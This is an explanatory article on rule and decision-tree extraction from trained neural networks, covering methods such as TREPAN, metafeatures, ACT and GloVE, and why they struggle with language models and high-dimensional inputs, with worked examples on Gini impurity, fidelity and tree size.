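# Why rule and tree extraction has not scaled to language and high-dimensional models

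## How a tree or rule set is extracted from a trained network

Rule extraction is a family of machine learning methods that turn a trained neural network into a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read and that gives nearly the same answers as the network. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, for largely the same reason throughout. A network that screens loan applications or flags heart disease may be accurate, but nobody can check its decisions by looking at the hundreds or thousands of numerical weights (billions, in the largest current models) that hold what it has learned. Rule extraction gives a loan officer or a doctor a page of rules they can check instead.

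Extraction methods work well on small tables of data but mostly have not worked on language or other data with very many inputs. There are several reasons, which are easier to understand once the ordinary procedure is clear.

### Trees, rules and surrogates

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) includes an invented example for heart disease. The top node sorts patients by the result of a resting ECG. Further down, one node tests the patient's sex and another tests whether cholesterol exceeds 200, and every path ends in "disease" or "okay". The question at a node is called a *split*, and an end point is called a *leaf*. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule whose conditions are joined by "and", so a tree with eight leaves gives eight rules. Trees and rule sets are therefore interchangeable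 for most purposes here.

People usually grow decision trees directly from data. In rule extraction, they train the tree as a *surrogate*, a simple model that reproduces the outputs of a more complex one, including its mistakes. If the network rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, a good surrogate rejects that applicant too. The main measure of success is therefore *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original model, rather than accuracy, which measures agreement with the truth.

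### Reading rules off the weights

There are two main routes to a surrogate. The *decompositional* route opens the network and writes rules for each unit inside it. The *pedagogical* route leaves the network closed and trains a tree on its answers. (Craven calls them "local" and "global".)

A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a function that, in older networks, pushes it towards 0 or 1. Craven's smallest example has one output unit and five true-or-false inputs, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a constant of −9. The unit switches on when the total is above zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because neither of the remaining inputs can lower it. "If 1 and 2 and not 5, then on" is therefore a valid rule. It can't be made more general, because dropping any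 condition would allow cases where the unit stays off. A full search finds two more such rules (1 and 2 and 3; 1 and 3 and not 5), and the three together describe the unit exactly.

For a network with hidden layers, the extractor does this at every unit and then substitutes the rules for the hidden units into the rules for the outputs. A unit with n binary inputs has up to 2ⁿ input combinations to search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a method that shortens both the search and the resulting rules. The method groups links with similar weights, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, discards groups that make no difference, and retunes the constants. The resulting rules often have the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". In the paper's illustration, four rules are replaced by the single rule "if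 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A".

This approach assumes that each unit is either on or off and, if people are to understand the rules, that each unit stands for something. The second assumption was reasonable for Towell and Shavlik because they built their networks from hand-written rules. Each unit for a rule's premise or conclusion started with a meaning, and training usually preserved it. Units in an ordinary network don't start with meanings. In the systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) mainly object to the approach because networks tend to spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts, so the rule for a single unit may not describe any particular concept. The merged rule sets also tend to grow as layers are added.

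Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tried to keep the rigour and drop the unit-by-unit rules. His method checks a proposed rule against the network as a whole. It assumes the inputs lie in the range that the rule gives and the output is the *opposite* of what the rule predicts, then works out by linear programming what range each unit's activation could take. If no consistent set of activations exists, the rule is proven. (Surveys disagree about where to file this. El Mekkaoui and colleagues put it in a hybrid class, while Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, call it pedagogical.)

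In the mid-1990s, Thrun tested the method on a small network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, looking for rules that say which joint positions are safe. The rules were correct by construction, but there were a great many of them. The first 100 covered 47.8 per cent of the space of joint positions, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 per cent, because each new rule near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions covers very little of the space. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that a general method for mapping networks accurately into compact rules would ever exist.

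### Training a tree on the network's answers

The pedagogical approach only requires running the network. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, describe the standard version, which replaces the true labels in a data set with the model's predictions and then fits an ordinary decision tree to the relabeled data. They use CART, one of the two most common tree-growing algorithms.

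Suppose a bank has a very small network that takes an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in their current job. The network computes income − 2 × debt + years and outputs "approve" if the total is above 32. The person extracting the tree does not know the formula or the threshold. She runs ten past applications through the network and records each output. She does not use information about whether those ten people repaid their loans.

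| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 3 | 2 | refuse |
| B | 22 | 9 | 7 | refuse |
| C | 27 | 1 | 4 | refuse |
| D | 31 | 14 | 1 | refuse |
| E | 36 | 5 | 10 | approve |
| F | 42 | 16 | 3 | refuse |
| G | 48 | 6 | 5 | approve |
| H | 55 | 21 | 6 | refuse |
| I | 63 | 8 | 2 | approve |
| J | 74 | 24 | 12 | approve |

Next comes the choice of the top split. CART scores candidates by *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed a group of rows is. If a fraction p₁ of the rows has the first answer, p₂ the second, and so on, then

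G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

A group whose rows all have the same answer has G = 0, and an even mix of two answers has G = 0.5. The full table has four approvals and six refusals, so G = 1 − (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.48. A split produces two groups, and its score is the average of their impurities, weighted by the number of rows in each. The algorithm tries every threshold between neighbouring values in every column and keeps the split with the lowest score.

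The best split here is "income above 33.5". The four applicants below that threshold are all refusals (G = 0), and the six above it are four approvals and two refusals (G = 0.444). The weighted score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.444 = 0.267. Splitting on years in the job gives 0.30 at best, and splitting on debt gives 0.40 at best.

The low-income group is pure, so it becomes a leaf marked "refuse". The algorithm repeats the search on the other six rows, where the best split is "debt above 12". The three applicants with smaller debts are all approved. Of the three with larger debts, F and H are refused and J is approved.

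Suppose the person set the maximum depth at two questions. Growth then stops, and each leaf takes the majority answer of its rows. The tree comes to three rules:

- If income is at most 33.5, refuse.
- If income is above 33.5 and debt is at most 12, approve.
- If income is above 33.5 and debt is above 12, refuse.

The depth limit is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because a tree that nobody can read has no advantage over the network. Ramon and colleagues limit the tree to a depth of five questions, which allows at most 32 rules.

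The last step is to measure fidelity. The tree and the network agree on every applicant except J, so fidelity is 9 out of 10. A real study would measure agreement on rows that weren't used to grow the tree, because using the same rows tends to overstate fidelity. Fidelity can also mislead when one answer is rare. If a network approves one applicant in fifty, a "tree" with a single leaf marked "refuse" has a fidelity of 98 per cent but explains nothing. Ramon and colleagues therefore also report *f-score fidelity*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against the model's answers rather than the truth. In the example, the network approves all three applicants that the tree approves, so precision is 1. The network approves four applicants in total, so recall is 0.75. The f-score fidelity is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86, compared with zero for the one-leaf tree.

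One more question would classify J correctly, but three different splits would do this equally well: income above 64.5, years in the job above 9, or debt above 22.5. The debt split would approve applicants for having a large enough debt. Ten rows are too few to show which split is right, and a slightly different sample might change the choice. (Ramon and colleagues also measure this problem, which they call *stability*.) Querying the network again can show which split is right. If J has three years in the job instead of twelve, the total drops from 38 to 29 and the network refuses the loan. If J's debt is cut to 15, the network still approves the loan, so the debt rule is wrong.

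### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, in the mid-1990s. In an ordinary tree algorithm, the top split uses the whole table, but a split four levels down may rest on only a handful of rows. TREPAN can generate more rows and use the network as an *oracle* to label them.

To generate rows that reach a node deep in the tree, TREPAN collects the conditions on the path to it (income above 33.5 and debt above 12, say) and draws random rows that satisfy them. It draws each column's values from that column's own distribution in the training data. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik considered at least 1,000 rows, real and generated, before fixing any split. Because this version of the sampling draws each column separately, it ignores how the columns are related, so some of the generated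 applicants will have very implausible combinations of values. This weakness is probably tolerable for a table of a dozen columns.

TREPAN can also split on more than one column at a time. Besides testing one column against one threshold, it can use an *m-of-n* split, which is satisfied when at least m of n listed conditions hold. A loan tree might have a node for "at least two of: income above 50, debt below 10, more than five years in the job". An ordinary tree needs several nodes to express that. To build the split, TREPAN first finds the best single condition, using gain ratio instead of Gini. It then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, for as long as the score improves.

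It grows the tree in an unusual order as well, always expanding the node with the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network there. With a fixed budget of nodes, this spends them where the tree is wrong most often. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is confident, from further queries, that nearly everything reaching it gets the same answer. Otherwise growth ends at a set size, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

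Craven and Shavlik tested it on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer and 40 hidden units. The table below includes C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained on the true labels.

| Task | Input variables | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
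| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

The extracted trees outperformed trees trained on the raw data on every task, significantly so on all but the promoter task. They were also small, averaging 9 to 12 internal nodes, whereas C4.5 needed 155 on the protein-coding task. On the promoter task, however, the extracted tree disagrees with the network on about one sequence in seven, and it classifies the DNA correctly slightly more often than it matches the network. The tree is a fine classifier, but it describes that particular network rather loosely.

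Craven and Shavlik wrote that the method "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces". At the time, 64 input variables was a lot. In his thesis, Craven later applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks, an exchange-rate predictor and a network that controlled elevators.

### Where the record of success lies

Most later work has stayed with small networks and low-dimensional data. Ramon and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly validated rule extraction on low-dimensional, dense data, such as the public UCI benchmarks, with up to about 50 input variables. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods, dating from 1988 onward, with a burst in the 1990s and a revival in recent years. Citing an earlier review, they report that most methods were meant for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

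The number of input variables is a more serious limit than depth. Depth is a problem for methods that read rules off a network's units. A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so a hundred layers add only the time needed to run them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore judge such model-agnostic surrogates the best fit for deep networks, though they warn that surrogates are approximations and can be wrong about the model. A large number of input variables is a problem for both kinds of method, because the tree's questions have to be about those variables. Dao and Lee conclude for roughly this reason that trees are hard to extend to audio, images or natural language.

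Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) survey 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, including methods for models other than neural networks. They also point out that decision trees and linear models, which are supposed to be readable, get harder to read as the dimensionality of the data rises. Researchers are still developing new methods, such as *CORTEX* (2025), which extracts rules and trees with a cost-sensitive procedure, and *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets.

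### A language model as the thing to explain

A language model is also a trained network, but its task is very different from a loan decision. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. For every token in that vocabulary, the model outputs the probability that it comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces all of the model's text, whether it is a translation, code or an answer to a question about tax.

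The procedure above can't be applied directly to a language model's output. Each leaf holds one of a few answers, and fidelity measures how often the tree and the network give the same answer. A language model instead outputs a list of 50,000 probabilities that changes with almost every input. One could treat the most probable next token as the answer, but the tree would then have 50,000 possible answers and would have to account for French spelling, arithmetic and the plots of novels all at once.

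So whoever wants a surrogate has to narrow the question first. Suppose the question is whether a product review is favourable. The input is the text of a review followed by a fixed request to say, yes or no, whether the reviewer liked the product. Of the model's many output probabilities only two matter, the one for "yes" and the one for "no", and the larger counts as the model's answer. The language model has now become a classifier with two outputs, like the bank's network. Anyone can collect ten thousand reviews, run them through, and have a labelled data set by the end of the day. (The closest case in Ramon and colleagues' experiments is sentiment in tweets about airlines, with classifiers trained on word frequencies rather than a language model.)

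A tree extracted this way describes the model's behaviour only on one question, in one wording, over reviews like the ones collected. Even a very good tree would be a surrogate for only a small part of the model.

Most of the procedure for tabular data carries over to text unchanged, including the labelling, the Gini scores, the depth limit and the count of agreements. The first difficulty is choosing the columns. A loan application is already divided into income, debt and years in a job, but a review of a hundred tokens is one of roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences, and someone has to decide what to measure about it before the tree can make its first split.

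## Choosing what the tree may ask: words, pixels and better questions

The simplest way to turn a text into a row of a table is to give every word its own column. A review gets a 1 under "refund" if it contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't, and the tree-growing algorithm then runs exactly as it did on the bank's applicants. The table is very wide and almost all zeros. For the airline tweets that Ramon and colleagues used, it has 5,183 columns and 99.82 per cent of the cells are zero, so the average tweet has a 1 in about nine columns.

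Records of what people buy, watch or like are similarly sparse. Ramon and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Facebook users, who had liked on average 170 of 55,814 pages. The best predictors of high intelligence included the pages for "Science", "The Colbert Report" and "Curly Fries". Most of the people whom the model classifies as intelligent never liked any of these three pages, so the pages don't explain their classifications.

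### Why one word makes a poor split

The number of inputs in which a variable is nonzero is its *coverage*, and low coverage limits how much a split can achieve. With two possible answers, the drop in Gini impurity from a yes-or-no split works out as

drop = 2w(1 − w)(p − q)²,

where w is the share of inputs that contain the word, p is the share of those inputs to which the model answers "yes", and q is the same share among the remaining inputs.

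Suppose a language model classifies half of 10,000 reviews as favourable, so the impurity before any split is 0.5. The word "superb" appears in 100 reviews (1 per cent), and the model classifies 95 of those as favourable. It classifies 4,905 of the other 9,900 as favourable, or 49.5 per cent. Splitting on "superb" lowers the impurity by 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.95 − 0.495)², or about 0.004.

A topic, such as complaints about faults and returns, might come up in 4,000 reviews (40 per cent). It is a much less reliable sign than "superb", since the model outputs "yes" for a quarter of these reviews. It outputs "yes" for two thirds of the other 6,000. The drop is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.667)², or about 0.083, twenty times the drop for "superb". A tree with only the topic split would match the model on 70 per cent of reviews, while one with only the "superb" split would match it on 50.9 per cent,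 hardly better than always giving the same answer.

More questions don't help much if they are all about rare words. Suppose a tree has at most five questions on each path, and each question checks for a word that appears in 1 per cent of reviews. At least 95 per cent of reviews contain none of the five words on the path of "absent" branches, so they all reach the same leaf and get the same answer. Even if no review contained more than one of these words and the model's output was "yes" for every review that contained one, fidelity would only reach 55 per cent.

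Some words are much more common than that. But a word that appears in nearly every review can't separate reviews either, because 1 − w is then close to zero, and the meaning of common words in the middle of the range tends to depend on their neighbours. "Not" matters a great deal in a review, but it suggests a negative opinion in "not good" and a more positive one in "not bad".

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, grew word-based trees on several collections of text and found that the nodes often tested generic words such as "our" and "any". On film reviews, half of them positive, a tree with two questions per path correctly predicted the reviewer's verdict for 66.8 per cent of new reviews. Allowing five questions raised accuracy on the training reviews from 68.2 to 76.2 per cent but left it at 66.8 per cent on new ones, because the extra questions fitted patterns specific to the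 training set.

### Nine data sets and no deep network

Ramon and colleagues proposed having the tree split on groups of variables, which they call *metafeatures*. A person can group the variables by hand, for instance by sorting Facebook pages into categories, or an algorithm can find the groups.

The automatic version approximates the full table X, which has n rows and m columns, as the product of two smaller tables, X ≈ LR, where L has k columns and R has k rows. The person doing the extraction picks k, the number of groups. Each column of R gives one word's weight in each group, and the method assigns the word to the group where its weight is largest. A document's score on a group is the share of its words in that group. A split might read "more than 8 per cent of the words are in group 12", and someone has to look through the words with the largest weights in group 12 to work out what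 it is about. Ramon and colleagues assume, but did not test, that people can make sense of the groups.

They compared the two kinds of split on seven behavioural data sets and two textual ones, using trees at most five questions deep. The table gives results for raw variables first, then for automatic groups. The "one answer" column estimates the fidelity of a tree with a single leaf. It is calculated from the class balance they report, which works because they set the model's threshold so that it gives each answer about as often as that answer appears in the training data.

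| Data set and task | Input variables | One answer | Fidelity (%) | F-score fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100, viewer's gender | 1,682 | 71.1 | 72.4 / 75.3 | 82.0 / 84.1 | 5.9 / 5.5 |
| Movielens1m, viewer's gender | 3,883 | 71.7 | 75.5 / 78.9 | 34.4 / 57.8 | 8.5 / 75.2 |
| Airline tweets, sentiment | 5,183 | 83.9 | 90.5 / 90.8 | 64.0 / 65.5 | 33.1 / 17.7 |
| Facebook likes, gender | 5,357 | 67.6 | 75.1 / 81.7 | 41.4 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 18.8 |
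| Yahoo Movies, viewer's gender | 11,915 | 71.1 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 85.6 / 86.8 | 22.6 / 18.9 |
| Tafeng supermarket, shopper's age | 23,719 | 54.8 | 68.7 / 69.4 | 58.3 / 62.2 | 20.4 / 76.6 |
| 20news posts, atheism or not | 41,356 | 95.8 | 96.4 / 96.1 | 32.7 / 27.7 | 26.5 / 15.8 |
| Libimseti dating site, gender | 166,353 | 55.5 | 77.2 / 94.5 | 76.7 / 94.1 | 24.3 / 65.4 |
| Flickr pictures, popularity | 190,991 | 63.1 | 63.2 / 83.7 | 0.8 / 78.1 | 38.4 / 38.7 |

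Grouping gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets. The average gain over all nine was 6.05 points, a statistically significant difference. The coverage problem was worst on Flickr, where the tree on raw variables had a fidelity of 63.23 per cent, the same as a single leaf marked "not popular" would get. Its f-score fidelity of 0.84 per cent confirms that it almost never predicted anything else. With groups, fidelity rose to 83.69 per cent and f-score fidelity to 78.09 per cent. Across the nine data sets, the gain in fidelity had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the best group reduced Gini impurity than the best single variable did.

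The average depends heavily on Flickr and Libimseti, though. The other seven data sets gained 2.4 points on average. Libimseti is also unusual because a five-question tree on raw variables predicted users' true gender better (94.38 per cent) than the model it was supposed to explain (82.71 per cent). Ramon and colleagues conclude that the complex model was unnecessary there. Some of the Libimseti figures are also inconsistent. Another tree reportedly matched the truth for 99.63 per cent of users and the model for 93.12 per cent, which is only possible if the model's accuracy was above 92 per cent rather than the reported 82.71 per cent.

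The two text collections are the most relevant to explaining a language model, and grouping barely changed fidelity on them. Fidelity rose by a quarter of a point on the tweets and fell by about the same amount on 20news. These are only two data sets, and other ways of grouping words might do better, but the evidence that grouping helps comes from records of behaviour.

The 20news results are a real case of the rare-class problem from the bank example, since only 4.24 per cent of the posts were about atheism. The tree's fidelity of 96.38 per cent is the highest in the table, but a single leaf marked "not atheism" would get about 95.8 per cent. The f-score fidelity of 32.68 per cent is a fairer measure, because the tree misses most of what the model does.

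High fidelity can also be misleading when there is no rare class. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict a number and found surrogates that tracked the networks closely but failed to reproduce what made them better than a simpler model. Several of these surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

To measure stability, Ramon and colleagues drew ten resamples of the training data, extracted a tree from each, and for every pair of trees divided the number of variables they shared by the number that appeared in either. On Movielens100 the raw-variable trees scored 5.9 per cent, so trees extracted from the same model with slightly different samples used almost entirely different films. Grouping the variables made the trees more stable on five data sets and less stable on four, with no significant difference overall. Stability was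 high (65 to 77 per cent) on the three data sets where the best number of groups was ten, but trees that choose from so few groups are likely to overlap.

The advantage of hand-made groups is that people already know what they mean. Two data sets had such groups. On Facebook likes, they reached 77.7 per cent fidelity, between the scores for the raw pages and the automatic groups. On Movielens1m, 18 hand-made film categories reached only 71.5 per cent, worse than the individual films and no better than a tree with a single leaf.

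The model in all of these comparisons was a logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as the bank's small network does. It has no hidden layers or interactions between words, but it was still hard to copy with a small tree, because its answer depends on thousands of small weights, while each path in the tree can test only five variables. Training the model on fewer variables usually makes it less accurate. Ramon and colleagues cite a benchmark of 41 behavioural data sets in which a great many variables contributed to the predictions. A language model is even harder to copy, because the effect of a word also depends on the words around it.

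### From pixels to objects

A pixel has the same weaknesses as a word, and it also has no fixed meaning. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left may change the answer to "is pixel 312 dark?" even though the digit is the same. In 2017 Frosst and Hinton avoided single-pixel questions when they distilled a network into a *soft* decision tree for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each node in their tree weighs all 784 pixels at once and sends the image down both branches with different probabilities. At every node, the reader sees a faint picture of weights instead of a question. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) groups this work with VIPER, which extracts trees from networks that play games or control machines.

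VIPER's trees play Pong from a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*). In the paper's simplified version of Pong, the description is five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The tree outputs "left", "right" or "stay".

The extraction follows the pedagogical route with two changes. First, because a tree that makes a small mistake may drift into positions that the network never reached, VIPER runs each new tree in the game, labels the positions it reaches with the network's moves, and adds them to the training data. Second, VIPER gives more weight to positions where the worst move would do serious harm, so that the tree doesn't use its splits on positions where any move will do. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and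 played perfectly.

Because every split is a simple inequality on a measured quantity, Bastani and colleagues could also check the tree mathematically. They tried to prove that the player never loses the simplified game, found a case in which it does, and fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

This worked because somebody had already turned the screen into positions and velocities. Bastani and colleagues consider that reasonable for safety-critical systems, where engineers need a symbolic model anyway. Later work on Atari games also starts from objects, including SCoBots, which *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits with the first consistently interpretable Atari policies. An equivalent for text is much harder to find, because nobody can write down a few numbers that capture what a product review means, as five numbers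 do for the state of a simple Pong game.

### Splits as questions in plain language

One option is to give the surrogate measurements computed from the text. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does this for a language model that grades essays. A random forest (a large set of trees whose predictions are averaged) reproduced 81 to 95 per cent of the variation in the model's scores. This is good evidence that better input features help, but a forest is too big to read as a set of rules, and simpler summaries of the same features reproduced the scores less well.

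Grari and colleagues instead let each node ask a question in ordinary English, which a language model answers for every text. ACT, short for Agentic Classification Tree, finds its questions by trial and revision:

1. It starts with an uninformative question that asks whether the example belongs to the positive class, without saying what the positive class is.
2. A language model answers the question for every training text, which splits the texts into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and ACT computes the Gini impurity of the split.
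3. A language model compares the texts that ended up on the right side with those on the wrong side and describes what distinguishes them.
4. From that description, a language model rewrites the question.
5. After ten or twenty rounds, ACT keeps the question with the lowest impurity and moves on to the next node.

In one example, the task is to distinguish tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis. The first revised question covers severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever, and the second covers only coughing up blood. Impurity falls from 0.495 to 0.470 and then to 0.468.

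The table compares ACT with the word-based trees and with asking a language model the whole question, letting it do some reasoning before it answers. ACT and the direct question were each run with four small language models, and their figures are averages over the four. "Questions per text" is the average number of nodes that a text passes through in ACT's tree.

| Task | Word tree | Asking directly | ACT | Questions per text |
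|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.8% | 94.1% | 95.1% | 2.3 |
| Spam emails | 92.7% | 89.4% | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 92.8% | 84.5% | 93.4% | 2.6 |
| Tuberculosis | 78.8% | 62.3% | 72.8% | 3.1 |
| Bank customers leaving | 63.2% | 49.8% | 65.2% | 3.0 |

(Jailbreak prompts are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules.)

On the film reviews, a tree at most three levels deep improves from 66.8 to 95.1 per cent when it splits on questions instead of words. Developing the questions as the tree grows also seems to matter. When Grari and colleagues had a language model tag each review with a set of concepts first, then grew an ordinary tree on the tags, the result was only 58.1 per cent. The word tree still does better on tuberculosis, probably because a few telltale phrases are enough to decide many of the cases.

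These figures are accuracies, though, and Grari and colleagues fitted their trees to the true labels, so ACT is a standalone classifier. Turning it into a surrogate would only require replacing the true labels with another model's answers, but their experiments don't show how faithful the surrogate would be.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, did measure fidelity. They used a method called GloVE to extract rules from two language models, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, that judge whether a prompt is harmful. For each prompt, a separate language model suggests concepts for and against the judge's decision. LIME, a standard explanation method, finds the individual words that most influenced the judge, and a language model discards any concept those words don't support. GloVE then merges similar concepts into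 general rules of the form "harmful if the prompt asks for a weapon, despite a video-game setting".

They compared GloVE with a decision tree over words on seven collections of prompts. For Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules agreed with the judge on 71 to 98 per cent of prompts, while the word tree agreed on 22 to 71 per cent. For LlamaGuard, the word tree had higher fidelity than GloVE on five of the seven collections, but on two of those five it had the same problem as the 20news tree. On XSTest, which checks whether models overreact to harmless requests that look dangerous, the word tree's fidelity was 63 per cent and its f-score fidelity was 8 per cent, compared with 60 and 66 per cent for GloVE. Concepts therefore have a fairly clear advantage over words for Granite Guardian, but the results for LlamaGuard are mixed.

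Readable rules did little to help people predict the judge's verdicts. Gajcin et al. gave 18 colleagues either GloVE's rules or the word tree and asked them to predict the verdict on ten XSTest prompts. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60 per cent of the time and those given the word tree 58 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but Gajcin et al. say that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

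### What a black-box split gives up

Every reader understands "Income above 33.5" the same way and can check it, but the answer to "Does the reviewer sound disappointed?" depends on which language model is asked and how the question is worded. A tree of such questions therefore explains one network by relying on another. The choice of answering model can make a large difference. On the tuberculosis task, the same ACT settings gave 68.3 per cent accuracy with one small model and 82.3 per cent with another. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinated or inconsistent answers can still affect their trees.

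A single node can also hide part of the reasoning. On spam, the average path through ACT's trees was 1.14 questions long, so the first question alone classified at least 86 per cent of the emails. If that question is close to "is this spam?", the tree is readable but doesn't explain why an email is spam. The same problem may affect the film reviews, since a language model asked directly already classifies 94.1 per cent of them correctly.

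This makes fidelity harder to interpret. Two models that each classify 95 per cent of reviews correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, however differently they work. A surrogate that relies on a capable language model could therefore score 90 per cent on fidelity because both models are good at the task. The answering model on its own, asked to classify each review directly, would be a fairer baseline than the single leaf. The surrogate captures something specific to the model it imitates only to the extent that it beats this baseline, and in particular if it reproduces that model's mistakes.

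A test by Gajcin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. They pasted unrelated text around prompts from one collection, and Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. This is a failure for a surrogate, though they count it as robustness. The rules and Granite Guardian had been about equally accurate on that collection, so they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the prompts after the change. Someone who relied on the rules would not have learned that irrelevant text can make the judge less accurate.

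The questions may be biased in a similar way. A language model that proposes splits will tend to suggest things that sound relevant to the subject, like symptoms for a disease. If the network under study relies on the length of the review or a quirk of punctuation, the search may never propose the right question. A word-based tree is built by testing every column in the data, so exclamation marks would be tested too if they had a column.

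Some of the older tools also stop working. Bastani and colleagues could use a solver to look for a losing position because their splits were inequalities, but no solver can handle "does the reviewer sound disappointed?". TREPAN generated random rows for nodes with too few examples, which is harder to do with text. Somebody would have to produce new reviews that complain about delivery, don't mention the price and sound disappointed, and would probably use a language model for that too. Cost is a smaller problem, since growing one of ACT's smaller trees on 600 cases cost about 1 to 19 dollars, depending on the model.

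People can at least check individual answers, though some questions are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a patient's description mentions coughing up blood, but two careful readers may well disagree about whether an email seems manipulative. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found a similar difference in photographs of the retina. A surrogate could predict concepts more consistently when they came from a model that outlines visible structures, such as blood vessels, than when they came from a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). The paper recommends explicitly testing the reliability of concepts from the vision-language model. *GPTree* (2024), an earlier tree for venture-capital decisions, mixes questions for a language model with nodes that run ordinary code, which anyone who can read the code can check completely. Narrow questions like these keep most of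 what made the loan tree useful, but the tree needs more of them because each answer gives less information than the answer to a broad question.

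## How large the extracted tree becomes

The size of a tree depends on how many input variables affect the answer and on how they combine, so a table with many columns can still have a tiny tree. People often say rule extraction fails on text because trees grow exponentially with the number of input variables, but this is only partly true.

Suppose a model has a million yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only three of them. Those three have eight possible combinations of values, so a tree with eight leaves can match the model exactly without testing any other input. The irrelevant inputs don't make this tree bigger, but they do make it harder to find. The algorithm has to score a million candidates at every node, and if there are few rows of data, some irrelevant inputs will look useful by chance.

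A model with very few inputs can also need a huge tree. The bank's network has only three inputs, but it compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only follow the resulting sloping boundary in steps, like a staircase. If the inputs can be any number, no finite tree matches the network everywhere. (Thrun's robot arm needed thousands of rules for much the same reason.)

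### Adding up evidence

Trees are bad at adding things up, even when every input is just yes or no. Suppose a review has 21 features, such as its comments on price or delivery, each either favourable or unfavourable. The model computes the *majority function*, which outputs "yes" if at least 11 of them are favourable.

A tree for it tests one feature at a time and can stop as soon as 11 answers agree. With n = 2k + 1 features it can stop at k + 1 matching answers, and the smallest possible tree has

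leaves = 2 × C(2k + 1, k + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see why no smaller tree works, take an input with exactly k + 1 favourable features. Its path has to test all of them, because changing an untested one would change the right answer without changing the leaf. Two inputs with different sets of k + 1 favourable features can't share a leaf, since the shared path would include a favourable answer that one of them doesn't have. So there are at least C(2k + 1, k + 1) leaves marked "yes", and by the same argument at least as many marked "no".

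A decision tree that outputs "yes" when most features are favourable needs 6 leaves for three features, 20 for five and 705,432 for 21. At that size, adding two more features multiplies the number of leaves by almost four. A weighted sum can express the same 21-feature function in one line, by counting the favourable features and outputting "yes" if the count is above 10.

TREPAN's m-of-n splits are one way around this, because "at least 11 of these 21" is a single node. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure the complexity of such a rule by writing it out as plain if-then rules. The 11-of-21 rule becomes 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each. Another way is to let several trees vote. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that, for any fixed whole number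 c, n − 2c trees of size only about n^(c+1) each can compute the majority function of n inputs by voting. In the trivial case, 21 trees have one question each. But the reader then has to add up the votes, which is the step that a single tree couldn't express compactly.

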